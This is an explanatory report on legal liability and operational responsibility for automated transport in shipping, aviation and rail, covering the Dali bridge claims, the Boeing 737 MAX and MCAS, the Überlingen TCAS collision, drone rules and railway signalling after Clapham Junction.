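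Most of the remaining claimants had lost money when the port closed but owned nothing that the ship had damaged. The Supreme Court's 1927 decision in *Robins Dry Dock* generally bars such people from suing for negligence. On 25 August 2026 Bredar relied on it to dismiss claims by a sugar refiner, dockworkers who had lost work, and a shipping company whose vessels could not reach their berth, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims* (2026). Baltimore's claim for a broken water main survived, as did the county's claim for debris on its shore and claims for damaged cargo. Under this ruling, the dismissed claimants would recover nothing even if the owner's liability had no limit.

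Maryland also intends to pursue the shipbuilder, Hyundai Heavy Industries, which it says the NTSB found to be at fault. Grace Ocean and Synergy also sued the builder over alleged defects, but a federal court in Pennsylvania ruled on 3 August that the case should be heard elsewhere, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Court Says Dali Lawsuit Against Hyundai Should Be Heard Elsewhere*. Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told* reported that the two companies have appealed.

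### Mutual insurance and the case for an unbreakable limit

Shipowners insure most of their liability to others with protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are mutual insurers owned by the shipowners they cover. Members pay into a common fund that covers their claims, and the club can ask them for more money after a bad year. The larger clubs share the biggest claims among themselves and buy further insurance above that. Damage to the owner's own ship usually falls under a separate policy with other insurers.

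Baker describes from the drafting records how the states that drafted the 1976 convention agreed to make the limit harder to break in exchange for raising it. Under the older test, "actual fault or privity", an owner could lose its limit through simple negligence, so insurers had to allow for claims far above it. The drafters reasoned that if the limit was almost never broken, insurers could cover a higher one. They raised it, in some cases by 250 to 300 per cent according to the IMO, and allowed it to be broken only for misconduct close to the level at which an insurer may refuse to pay. The bargain helps claimants as well as owners, because a claimant who breaks the limit may win full damages from a company that has lost its insurance and owns little except a damaged ship.

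The main objection to a cap is that it weakens the owner's reasons to prevent accidents. An owner deciding whether to spend money on a second watchkeeper or a better alarm system will consider the damage it might have to pay for. If a collision could cost other people 100 million SDR and the owner's side would pay at most 19 million, the owner will leave the other 81 million out of the calculation. Article 4 also gives directors a reason not to ask about dangerous practices, because learning of one and understanding where it may lead puts the limit at risk.

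Other pressures replace some of the lost incentive. A club can charge members with poor records more, an owner may lose its ship and its customers after an accident, and safety inspectors can detain a badly run ship. The objection about directors is harder to answer, because none of these pressures rewards a director for finding out what happens on the bridge at night.

The *Dali* settlement casts some doubt on the claim that insurers need a low, firm cap. The companies and their insurers settled for far more than the limit they had claimed, and Maryland took the available insurance into account when agreeing to the sum. But one exceptional settlement does not show what insurance would cost if owners had to pay in full after every major accident. Smaller owners might struggle to afford the premiums.

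### Passengers, people on the ground and aircraft makers

Aviation also started with a cap but later dropped it for passengers. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 presumed that the airline was at fault and limited what it owed for each passenger. *Risk and Strict Liability* (Brüggemeier, 2012) describes this as a compromise between the strict liability of countries such as France and Germany and the supposed needs of a young industry.

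The Montreal Convention of 1999, which has replaced Warsaw for most international flights, divides a claim for death or injury into two tiers. In the first, the airline is strictly liable, even if the cause was a storm or an attack. Since 28 December 2024 this tier has covered proven losses up to 151,880 SDR per passenger, according to ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024). ICAO is the UN agency for civil aviation, and it reviews the figure for inflation every five years. The new limit was worth about $202,500 when ICAO announced it in *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024). Above that limit there is no ceiling, but the airline can avoid paying the excess by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame.

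Compensation depends on the loss a family can prove, and it can exceed the first-tier figure. A family that proves a loss of 100,000 SDR receives that amount, and one that proves a loss of 2 million SDR receives all of it unless the airline proves that it was not at fault. The standard ticket notice of IATA (2024), the airlines' trade association, accordingly states that there are no financial limits for death or bodily injury.

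The injury must result from an "accident", but courts have read that word to include terrorism and sexual assault by another passenger. Under the tiers, a family can recover the first 151,880 SDR without finding out why a flight computer failed. Above that, the airline has to explain what happened, and it has the maintenance records and flight data.

If the airline shows that a hidden design error was the sole cause and that it could not have known of the error, the family would have to claim the rest from the aircraft's maker under national product liability law, where the Montreal tiers do not apply. An airline that has paid can try to recover the money from the maker. Makers may therefore bear much of the cost of faulty automation, although a US statute bars most claims over small aircraft once the aircraft are 18 years old.

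The Montreal Convention does not cover people on the ground. When Brüggemeier was writing, states had tried and failed to agree on a widely accepted treaty for them, so national law applies. In England, the aircraft's owner or operator is strictly liable for damage on the ground, with no cap. Germany has combined strict liability, a cap and compulsory insurance since 1922. German courts have applied this rule even to harm from low-flying aircraft that touched nothing, including in a 1938 case about silver foxes.

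### Strict liability and fault on the railways

Prussia made its railway companies liable for accidents in 1838, when its only line ran 34 kilometres between Berlin and Potsdam. Under section 25 of its Railway Act, a company had to pay for any damage to the people and goods it carried, and to other people and their goods, unless it proved that the victim was at fault or that an unavoidable outside event had caused the damage. The danger of railways did not itself count as such an event. Brüggemeier traces part of the idea to the jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny, who probably had in mind the Roman rule that innkeepers and carriers by ship were responsible for their customers' goods even if they had not been careless.

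Companies could contract out of the rule, and regularly did so with passengers and staff. An 1871 act for the new German Empire closed this loophole. It covered only death and injury, but set no ceiling on liability. Its drafters still spoke of presumed fault, but a railway could not rebut the presumption by showing that it had been careful, so the liability was in effect strict. The act also helped to create a market for liability insurance in Germany, which made courts more willing to impose strict liability on businesses. It left out steamships because lawmakers thought the existing rules, which made a shipowner liable for its crew only if a crew member had done wrong, were sufficient.

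Germany's *Liability Act 1978* (1978), as translated by the University of Texas School of Law, requires a railway to pay for death, injury and property damage in its operation, even without fault, unless force majeure caused the accident. This strict liability is capped at 600,000 euros for each person killed or injured, or a pension of 36,000 euros a year. Property damage is capped at 300,000 euros per accident, except that damage to land has no cap. Victims can claim more under the general law if they prove fault. A driver hit by an unattended train would therefore have a claim up to these limits without having to examine the software.

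The United States kept fault as its general rule. A railway worker injured on the job must claim under the Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908 and prove that the railway's negligence played some part in the injury. Most other American workers get compensation through no-fault insurance, as German workers have since the 1880s. A railway worker can often recover more than that insurance pays, but may get nothing if the equipment failed without anyone's negligence.

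Rail passengers face a cap that resembles the maritime one, with important differences. The U.S. Code's *Limitations on rail passenger transportation liability* (2023) limits the total that all passengers can recover from all defendants after one accident. The cap was $200 million in 1997. Congress linked it to inflation in 2015, and in August 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation raised it from $322.9 million to $401.9 million. If 400 passengers had proven losses averaging $1.5 million, their claims would total $600 million, and each passenger would receive about two-thirds of their loss.

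The American rail cap is even firmer than the "virtually unbreakable" maritime limit. It has no exception for reckless conduct, and it includes punitive damages, which passengers can win only by showing "conscious, flagrant indifference" to safety. But it applies only to passengers' claims, not to those of neighbours, motorists or workers who claim under the 1908 act.

Congress adopted the cap for much the same reason as the drafters of the 1976 maritime convention. *Rail Passenger Liability Insurance and Indemnification Reform* (2026), a paper by a subcommittee of the Surface Transportation Board's Passenger Rail Advisory Committee, reports that insurers were withdrawing from passenger rail by the 1990s and credits the cap with nearly two decades of stability. But since 2019 insurance has become scarce and expensive again, and the cap now rises with inflation whether or not insurers can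 offer more cover.

Railways must buy insurance up to the new cap, and had 30 days to do so in 2026. The increase was expected to cost the Caltrain commuter line near San Francisco an initial $790,000, according to Smart Cities Dive. The subcommittee wants the cap cut back to $200 million or its automatic increases abolished, but the full committee has not formally adopted this proposal. The subcommittee also suggests a national insurance pool for passenger railways, similar to the shipowners' clubs. The evidence in its paper supports the claim that a predictable cap helps insurers, but the case for a lower cap would be more convincing if the paper also counted what passengers would lose.

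### One loss under three regimes

Suppose an automated ship, an airliner and a train each kill three people and do 40 million SDR of damage to a terminal building. The families can prove losses of 1 million SDR for each death, so the total is 43 million SDR. The ship, of 10,000 tons, hits a quay and kills three dockworkers. The airliner, on an international flight, crashes into the building in England and kills three passengers. The train derails in Germany or the United States and kills three people at the terminal. The table shows what the owner or operator would owe, taking an SDR as worth about 1.2 euros.

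| Accident | If it was careless | If nobody was careless |
|---|---|---|
| Ship of 10,000 tons under the LLMC | 9.34 million SDR | Nothing |
| Airliner in England | 43 million SDR | 40.46 million SDR |
| Train in Germany | 43 million SDR | 41.5 million SDR |
| Train in the United States | 43 million SDR | Nothing |

The careless shipowner pays the three families in full, because their claims total 3 million and the fund for them is 12.68 million. The remaining 9.68 million cannot be used for the building. The terminal's owner receives the 6.34 million in the property fund, about 16 per cent of the 40 million loss, and bears the other 33.66 million. If the same mistake had happened on a ship of more than 81,000 tons, the property fund would have covered the whole loss.

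Even without fault, the airline owes each family 151,880 SDR, and the aircraft's owner or operator owes the whole cost of the building. If the three victims had been on the ground, their families would also have recovered in full without proving fault. German law treats a building as part of the land, so the railway owes the full 40 million SDR even without fault, plus 500,000 SDR for each death. If the train had instead destroyed parked lorries and cargo worth 40 million SDR, the railway's strict liability for property would have stopped at about 250,000 SDR.

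Where the ship or the American train owes nothing, the victims may still have a claim against the maker of the faulty equipment if they can show that it was defective. A terminal owner usually has its own insurance, so a maritime cap on a loss like this one largely determines which insurer pays. The cap would hardly matter to the two fishermen in the invented accident, because their losses would be far below the ship's limit. But they would have to prove fault, and could get nothing if they failed.

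## The pilot in command and the approval of aircraft automation

An airline usually has to compensate injured passengers whether or not its pilots made a mistake, but one pilot has command of the aircraft. ICAO's *Annex 2*, which contains the international rules of the air, defines the pilot in command as the pilot whom the operator, or the owner of a private aircraft, has put in command and "charged with the safe conduct of a flight".

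Paragraph 2.3.1 of the annex, reproduced in imibo's *Pilot in command (PIC)*, makes the pilot in command responsible for following the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not". The responsibility therefore continues when a copilot or an autopilot is flying, or when the pilot in command is resting, as the captain of Air France 447 was when its emergency began. Paragraph 2.4 gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft. American law is similar. Under 14 CFR 91.3, reproduced in eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and has final authority over it. In an emergency the pilot may break the flight rules as far as the emergency requires, and must explain this in writing if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, asks.

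In *Who's the Boss*, the American pilots' association AOPA compares this authority to that of captains in the days of sail. The two offices are related, and until 1968 ICAO's rules of the air came with guidance on the maritime collision regulations. But a pilot has less freedom than a ship's master, for three reasons.

An airline may fly only under an air operator's certificate, which the regulator issues after examining the airline's manuals, training and maintenance. American rules give the airline "operational control", meaning authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. A dispatcher on the ground shares responsibility with the pilot for planning and releasing the flight. Once the flight is under way, the pilot commands the aircraft and everyone on board.

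Second, a pilot in controlled airspace needs a clearance from air traffic control. The clearance may extend only to a stated point, much like a train's movement authority. A pilot may refuse a clearance as unsafe and ask for another, but may deviate from one they have accepted only in an emergency or to avoid a collision.

Third, the pilot must fly the aircraft as the regulator approved it. Flag states and the private classification societies that inspect ships for them generally approve ships one by one, whereas a single type certificate can cover thousands of aircraft. A mistake in the design, or in the manufacturer's assumptions about pilots, is then present in every aircraft of that type.

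### How regulators approve automation

A regulator must approve an aircraft design, through type certification, before any aircraft of that design may carry passengers. For automation, the maker lists each function and the ways it could fail, including by acting when it should not, then ranks each failure condition by its effect on the aircraft, the crew and the passengers. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. European guidance on large aeroplanes gives the following limits, and American practice has long used much the same figures for the three most serious categories. The last column applies the limits to an imaginary fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

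| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | What the limit would allow in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 a year |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, smaller safety margins, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 30 a year |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on, a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | One in about three years |
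| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | One in about 330 years |

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. Large aircraft had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed for convenience, without counting, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them. In addition, no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophic condition.

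Software does not wear out, so engineers cannot measure a failure rate for it as they can for a pump. Regulators instead require more rigorous development where a failure would do more harm. At the strictest level, the maker traces every requirement through to the code and tests each condition that can affect a decision. This is good at catching code that departs from its requirements, but software built to dangerous requirements can pass every test and still crash the aircraft.

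The ranking also depends on how quickly the pilots respond. If a system pushes the nose down by mistake and the crew corrects it in three seconds, the failure may count as major. If the crew takes fifteen seconds, it may be catastrophic. The maker may assume a quick response if the signs are clear and the action is one ordinary pilots can be expected to take. That assumption can make the failure's permitted probability 10,000 times higher, and it removes the ban on relying on a single component.

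Approval therefore moves part of the responsibility for the flight to the manufacturer. The pilot in command still has to deal with a failure, but the manufacturer has told the regulator that an ordinary pilot can handle it. The manufacturer must report dangerous faults after the aircraft enters service, and the regulator can order every operator to make a repair. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a US federal appeals court held that victims can still sue the manufacturer over a defective design that the FAA had approved.

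The FAA lets some of the manufacturer's employees make certification findings on its behalf, which makes its check less independent. These employees know the design best, but they work for a company that wants its aircraft approved.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some steep manoeuvres they made the nose rise too easily. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted without a command from the pilots when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

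Boeing classed unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise it and respond within about four seconds. According to a 2020 report by the transport committee of the US House of Representatives, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. Boeing later let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated, instead of 0.6.

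The simulator tests of the assumption also left out the most likely cause of the stabiliser movement. In September 2019 the NTSB reported that Boeing had simulated the movement but not a faulty sensor that could cause it. A faulty sensor also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggers alerts about airspeed and altitude, so pilots had to find the real problem among several false ones.

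On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Because a replacement sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain countered it each time, then handed the controls to the first officer, who did not correct it enough. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Indonesian investigators identified nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and survived by switching off the stabiliser's motor, but did not report everything that had happened.

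Boeing and the FAA then reminded pilots of the procedure for switching off the motor. An internal FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Its pilots switched off the motor that moved the stabiliser, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel that moved it by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB and its French counterpart agreed that MCAS had played a central part, but objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's actions, including their failure to reduce speed.

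This objection is a fair criticism of the investigation, since airlines can learn from what the crew did, but it does not justify Boeing's assumption. The pilots had formal authority, a written procedure and about six minutes in the air, yet they had to work out within seconds what was wrong while the aircraft gave them misleading warnings. Boeing had certified the aircraft on the assumption that this capability gap did not exist.

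Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for about 20 months in the United States and longer in some other countries. The revised software compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA also began requiring simulator training. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move critical flight controls without a command from the crew.

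### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. The charge did not concern MCAS's reliance on a single sensor or the assumed pilot response time, which the certification process had allowed. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of the two employees, a former chief technical pilot, of separate fraud charges.

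Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts charged, and prosecutors agreed to drop the case if it met certain conditions. In May 2024 they concluded that Boeing had broken those conditions by failing to run a proper anti-fraud programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal. In May 2025 prosecutors agreed not to prosecute. Fortune (2025) reported that the new agreement required Boeing to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and allowed it to choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor.

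O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, despite doubts about whether the agreement served the public interest. Relatives of the victims appealed, but the Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately over the second agreement, that the challenge to the first no longer mattered because Boeing had broken it, and that the court had no power to review the dismissal itself. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer objected that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. The court refused to rehear the case in May 2026, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), and the charge against Boeing never went to a jury.

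The Fifth Circuit attributed both crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity" with the changes to MCAS. That explanation is much narrower than the investigators' findings, and it could mislead readers who do not know that Boeing had kept MCAS out of the manuals.

The civil courts went further. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability to the families of those killed in the Ethiopian Airlines crash, which left juries to decide only the damages. Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose name is on the appeal, lost her husband Mick, an engineer working for the United Nations, in the crash. Finn (2026) reports in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* that she heard Boeing admit full responsibility in open court in August 2026. The jury awarded the family $29 million, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

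### When pilots must obey the machine

In one situation, the rules require pilots to follow a machine over a human controller. Airliners carry an airborne collision avoidance system, usually a version called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by their radio transponders, independently of ground equipment. If two aircraft come dangerously close, their systems coordinate and issue instructions, called resolution advisories, for one crew to climb and the other to descend.

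On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo aircraft were on a collision course at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss controller noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend, 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later the collision avoidance systems on board (TCAS) issued instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL crew followed TCAS and the Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

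The controller was working two workstations alone, and maintenance had disabled the main telephone line and part of the ground-based collision warning. German investigators also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003 ICAO made explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

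The machine has priority because it has more up-to-date information than the controller, whose radar picture in this case refreshed only every 12 seconds, and because it receives the advice given by the other aircraft's system. Its advice works only if both crews follow it, so leaving the choice to each pilot would make it unreliable. The rule covers only one type of manoeuvre, lasting less than a minute, and a pilot who sees a mountain ahead may refuse.

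Even so, under the wording in The Wise Pilot's *Pilot-In-Command Responsibilities*, nothing relieves the pilot in command of responsibility for avoiding a collision, including by manoeuvres based on these advisories. ICAO rearranged that part of Annex 2 in 2006 to emphasise the pilot's responsibility. A pilot who correctly follows a bad advisory is still in command but would be hard to convict of negligence. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, the air traffic control company, over the organisation of the night shift. By then, a man whose wife and children had died in the collision had murdered the controller.

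### The moral crumple zone

In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), a history of responsibility for autopilots, Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang argue that as machines took over more of the flying, courts and the public kept holding pilots responsible for accidents while crediting automation with making flight safer. An early American case, *Brouse v. United States* (1949), fits this account. An army aircraft on autopilot had hit a private plane, and the court held that those in charge of an aircraft under "robot control" still had to keep a constant lookout. That was reasonable when an autopilot could hold a course but could not detect other aircraft, but it becomes less reasonable as the machine does more and the human finds it harder to follow what it is doing.

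Elish developed the argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's makers and its reputation. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France 447.

However, the crumple zone is largely wrong as a description of who pays damages in aviation. Victims often sue manufacturers and win. Boeing has paid heavily for the 737 MAX, and American makers of small aircraft faced so many claims that Congress introduced the 18-year limit in 1994. Pilots seldom pay damages themselves, because their airline is liable and has far more money.

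The theory is more accurate about who gets the blame, particularly at first. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive said that the pilots had not completely followed the procedures. Most lawsuits end in settlements, often confidential, so a maker may pay a large sum without the public learning what its engineers did wrong. The criminal cases did not fit the theory neatly, since prosecutors charged no pilot of either flight. The only individual they tried was a mid-ranking Boeing employee, whose lawyers called him a scapegoat, so the blame may still have fallen too low in the hierarchy.

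Elish chose a few famous accidents, which show that operators can be blamed unfairly but not how often they are. A better test would look at all accidents in which automation played a part and compare the investigators' findings with whom the airline dismissed, the prosecutor charged and the newspapers blamed.

### Aircraft with no pilot on board

ICAO has extended the existing system to remotely piloted aircraft. International flights need a licensed remote pilot, an airworthy aircraft with a certificate to show it, and a certified operator. ICAO adopted the operator certificate requirement in 2024, modelling it on the air operator's certificate. It became applicable on 26 November 2026, along with the airworthiness standards, which also cover the remote pilot's station. The standards are intended for cargo flights and aerial work, with passengers to come later, according to ICAO's council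 president, quoted in Freight News.

Important parts of the rules are still missing. Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO “agrees foundational principles of RPAS integration”* reports that in March 2026 an ICAO panel was finalising rules on how such aircraft detect and avoid others, on their radio link to the pilot and on their use of ordinary airports. In October, ICAO's legal committee confirmed that work must continue on how the Chicago Convention, the basic treaty on civil aviation, applies to aircraft without a pilot on board, according to Thome (2026) in *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation*.

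In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would depart more sharply from existing rules for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Companies would need a permit for lower-risk operations and a certificate for higher-risk ones, according to the law firm Crowell. Each would appoint an operations supervisor who, according to the training company Pilot Institute, would be "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all its drones. The wording closely follows 14 CFR 91.3, but it would give a pilot's formal authority to someone who oversees a whole fleet and may not be watching any particular flight. The approval process for the drones would also be much weaker, because makers would declare that their drones meet accepted technical standards instead of obtaining a full type certificate.

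The proposal would also require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones, except at airports and in the busiest airspace. The FAA reopened consultation on this in January 2026, and the US Government Accountability Office has since found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. On 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline, the final rule was still under White House review. Its text is not yet public, so the supervisor's role and the right-of-way rule may have changed.

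Britain's Law Commission recommends keeping the existing definition of a remote pilot and has declined to set a maximum number of drones per pilot, according to Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations*. If an aircraft may switch between remote and autonomous flight, the Commission wants the rules to specify who is responsible before, during and after each switch.

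The present rules require the operator to assign someone to avoid collisions, which is pointless if that person has no controls. For flights in which nobody can intervene, the Commission recommends instead requiring the operator to use an aircraft that can avoid collisions and obey its flight limits by itself. Autonomous drones would also have to carry flight recorders, so that investigators could find out what the software had done. The government's interim response was due by 20 November 2026, and its full response is due by May 2027.

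## Rail signalling: no movement without permission

A pilot may depart from an air traffic clearance in an emergency, but a train driver may not go beyond the train's movement authority. The driver must stop where it ends and wait, however clear the track looks. Drivers cannot steer around an obstacle, and at speed they often cannot stop within the distance they can see, so their safety depends on whoever gives the permission and on the equipment that keeps it accurate.

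### One junction, step by step

Suppose a branch line joins a main line at a set of points, the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another. An express is approaching on the main line while a local train waits on the branch. Both need the same track beyond the points.

Block working keeps trains apart by dividing the line into sections and normally allowing only one train in each section at a time. Early railways separated trains by time instead, according to *Train Signalling*, a 1930s staff booklet from the British railway company LMS. That method is dangerous if the train in front breaks down.

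On many lines, an electric current in the rails shows whether a section is occupied. The current holds a switch, called a relay, closed. When a train enters the section, its wheels connect the two rails and divert the current, so the relay opens and the signal behind the train turns red. Hidden (1989) explains in *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* that the signal stays red until the train has also cleared a safety margin beyond the section. Because a fast train needs a long distance to stop, a British driver normally passes a double yellow signal and then a single yellow before reaching a red.

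Interlocking prevents a signaller from setting conflicting points and signals. When the signaller requests a route for the express, the equipment checks that the points lie straight and that the local train has no route across them. It then locks the points and allows the express's signal to clear. The branch signal stays red, and the points cannot move until the express has passed. Early interlocking used metal bars that blocked the signaller's levers, while newer installations use relays or computers. A tired signaller can still delay the express, but cannot give both trains permission to cross the points at once.

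The circuit in the rails is also fail-safe, meaning that a fault leaves the system in its safe state. If the power fails or a wire breaks, the relay loses its current and drops open as it would for a train, so the signal turns red. Engineers call this a right-side failure. A wrong-side failure leaves a signal showing "proceed" when it should be red. When fail-safe equipment breaks down, it causes delays, and staff have to keep trains moving by spoken or written permission, without the equipment's usual protection against their mistakes.

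Unlike the safeguards above, automatic train protection stops the local train if its driver passes the red signal. The equipment calculates the latest point at which braking must begin, and applies the brakes if the driver has not done so by then. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the rate of braking, so a train at 120 km/h (33.3 metres per second) that slows by 0.6 metres per second every second needs about 930 metres. Britain's older Automatic Warning System is weaker, because a driver can cancel its warning horn and carry on.

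### The laws that made the equipment compulsory

On 12 June 1889 an excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh in Ireland. Its crew uncoupled the rear carriages so they could take the front part on first. The brakes on the rear carriages did not engage automatically when they were uncoupled. The carriages rolled back into a train that the railway had sent after them under the time-interval system, and eighty people died.

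The UK Parliament legislated in less than twelve weeks. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* let the Board of Trade, the government department that oversaw railways, order companies to adopt the block system and interlocking on passenger lines. It also wrote fail-safe design into law by letting the Board require continuous brakes, which work on every vehicle and apply themselves if the connection between vehicles fails.

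Under the act, the Board "may" give such orders, so companies were not compelled until it gave one. Before doing so, the Board had to hear the company and consider how much traffic the line carried. If a company disobeyed, the Board could ask a specialist tribunal, the Railway and Canal Commission, to enforce the order. To help pay for the work, companies could issue loan stock that ranked equal to or ahead of their existing stock. They also had to report safety staff who worked longer than a set number of hours. All these duties fell on the company rather than on the driver or signaller.

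The United States left most of its main lines without automatic train protection for much longer. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The signals were working, but text messages had distracted the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that positive train control, the American term for a broad form of automatic train protection, would have stopped the commuter train.

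The Rail Safety Improvement Act became law five weeks after the collision. It requires the largest freight railways, and railways with regular intercity or commuter services, to install positive train control on main lines that carry passengers or certain highly poisonous freight. The system must be designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, entry into track work zones without permission, and movement through points left in the wrong position. Railways choose the technology, but the Federal Railroad Administration must certify each system. Congress later moved the original 2015 deadline to 2018 and allowed extensions to 2020. By the end of 2020, positive train control was operating on all of the roughly 57,500 route miles that required it.

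European rules began instead with the problem that countries had developed incompatible protection systems, so a locomotive that crossed borders might need several. The European Union adopted a common one, the European Train Control System (ETCS), and set binding technical specifications for it. New trains must generally carry ETCS, and member states must equip the core of the trans-European network by the end of 2030. Older national systems may remain on other lines, and some of them do not check a train's speed continuously.

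### Who answers for what

The EU's Railway Safety Directive (2016/798) divides responsibility between infrastructure managers, which run the track and signalling, and railway undertakings, which run trains. Each must control the risks of its own part of the system, cooperate with the other and maintain a safety management system. Infrastructure managers need a safety authorisation, and railway undertakings need a safety certificate.

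Article 4 also covers manufacturers, maintenance firms and others whose work can affect safety. What they supply must meet the specified requirements and conditions of use, and they must report safety defects they discover. These duties do not relieve the infrastructure manager or train operator of their own.

| Who | What they answer for |
|---|---|
| Driver | Obeying signals and speed limits, and reporting anything that seems wrong |
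| Signaller | Setting routes, and giving permission by other means when equipment fails |
| Infrastructure manager | Designing, testing and maintaining the track and signalling, and training signallers |
| Train operator | Providing safe trains with working protection equipment, and training drivers |
| Signalling supplier | Delivering equipment that meets its safety requirements, explaining its conditions of use and reporting defects |

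The directive no longer binds Britain, but British regulations make a similar division. A collision at Southall in west London in 1997, after British Rail had been split up, showed how dangerous the boundary between companies can be. An express was running with its warning system switched off, and its operator had told neither the signaller nor the infrastructure company. Relying on that system, the signaller set a route for a freight train across the express's path. The express passed a red signal and hit the freight train, killing seven people. A court fined the train operator £1.5 million after hearing that it was guilty of a "dereliction of duty", according to The Irish Times' *Rail firm is fined a record £1.5m*.

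Drivers carry the greatest personal risk. In 1989 a driver passed a red signal at Purley, south of London, and five people died. The driver pleaded guilty to manslaughter and went to prison, although other drivers had often passed the same signal at red. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 2007.

### Clapham Junction: a loose wire

On 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train ran into the back of a stationary train near Clapham Junction in south London, then struck a third. Thirty-five people died and nearly 500 were injured. Every signal the driver passed had shown "proceed", but the driver came round a curve and found the stationary train too close to avoid. Anthony Hidden, a barrister, led the public inquiry.

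Two weeks earlier, a senior technician rewiring the circuits for a new signal had left one old wire connected at one end and loose and uninsulated at the other. The day before the accident, work on a neighbouring relay disturbed the wire, which touched its old terminal and fed current into a circuit that should have been dead. The relay for that section still opened when a train arrived, but the current bypassed it, so the signal did not turn red. Fail-safe design protects against faults that cut off current, but this fault supplied it.

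Hidden blamed the technician for the wiring errors, then examined why nobody had prevented or caught them. The supervisor had spent the day working outside and never entered the relay room. The engineer in charge of testing did not arrange an independent count of the wires, which would have revealed the extra one. A 1987 instruction required this count, but many testers did not think it was in force, and one senior tester had never read it.

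The technician had taken one day off in the previous 13 weeks. Hidden rejected physical exhaustion as the cause of the errors, but found that constant work had dulled the technician's concentration. Managers knew that staff regularly worked weekends, and nobody wanted to be the one to cancel a job. The 1889 act had already treated long hours as a safety matter.

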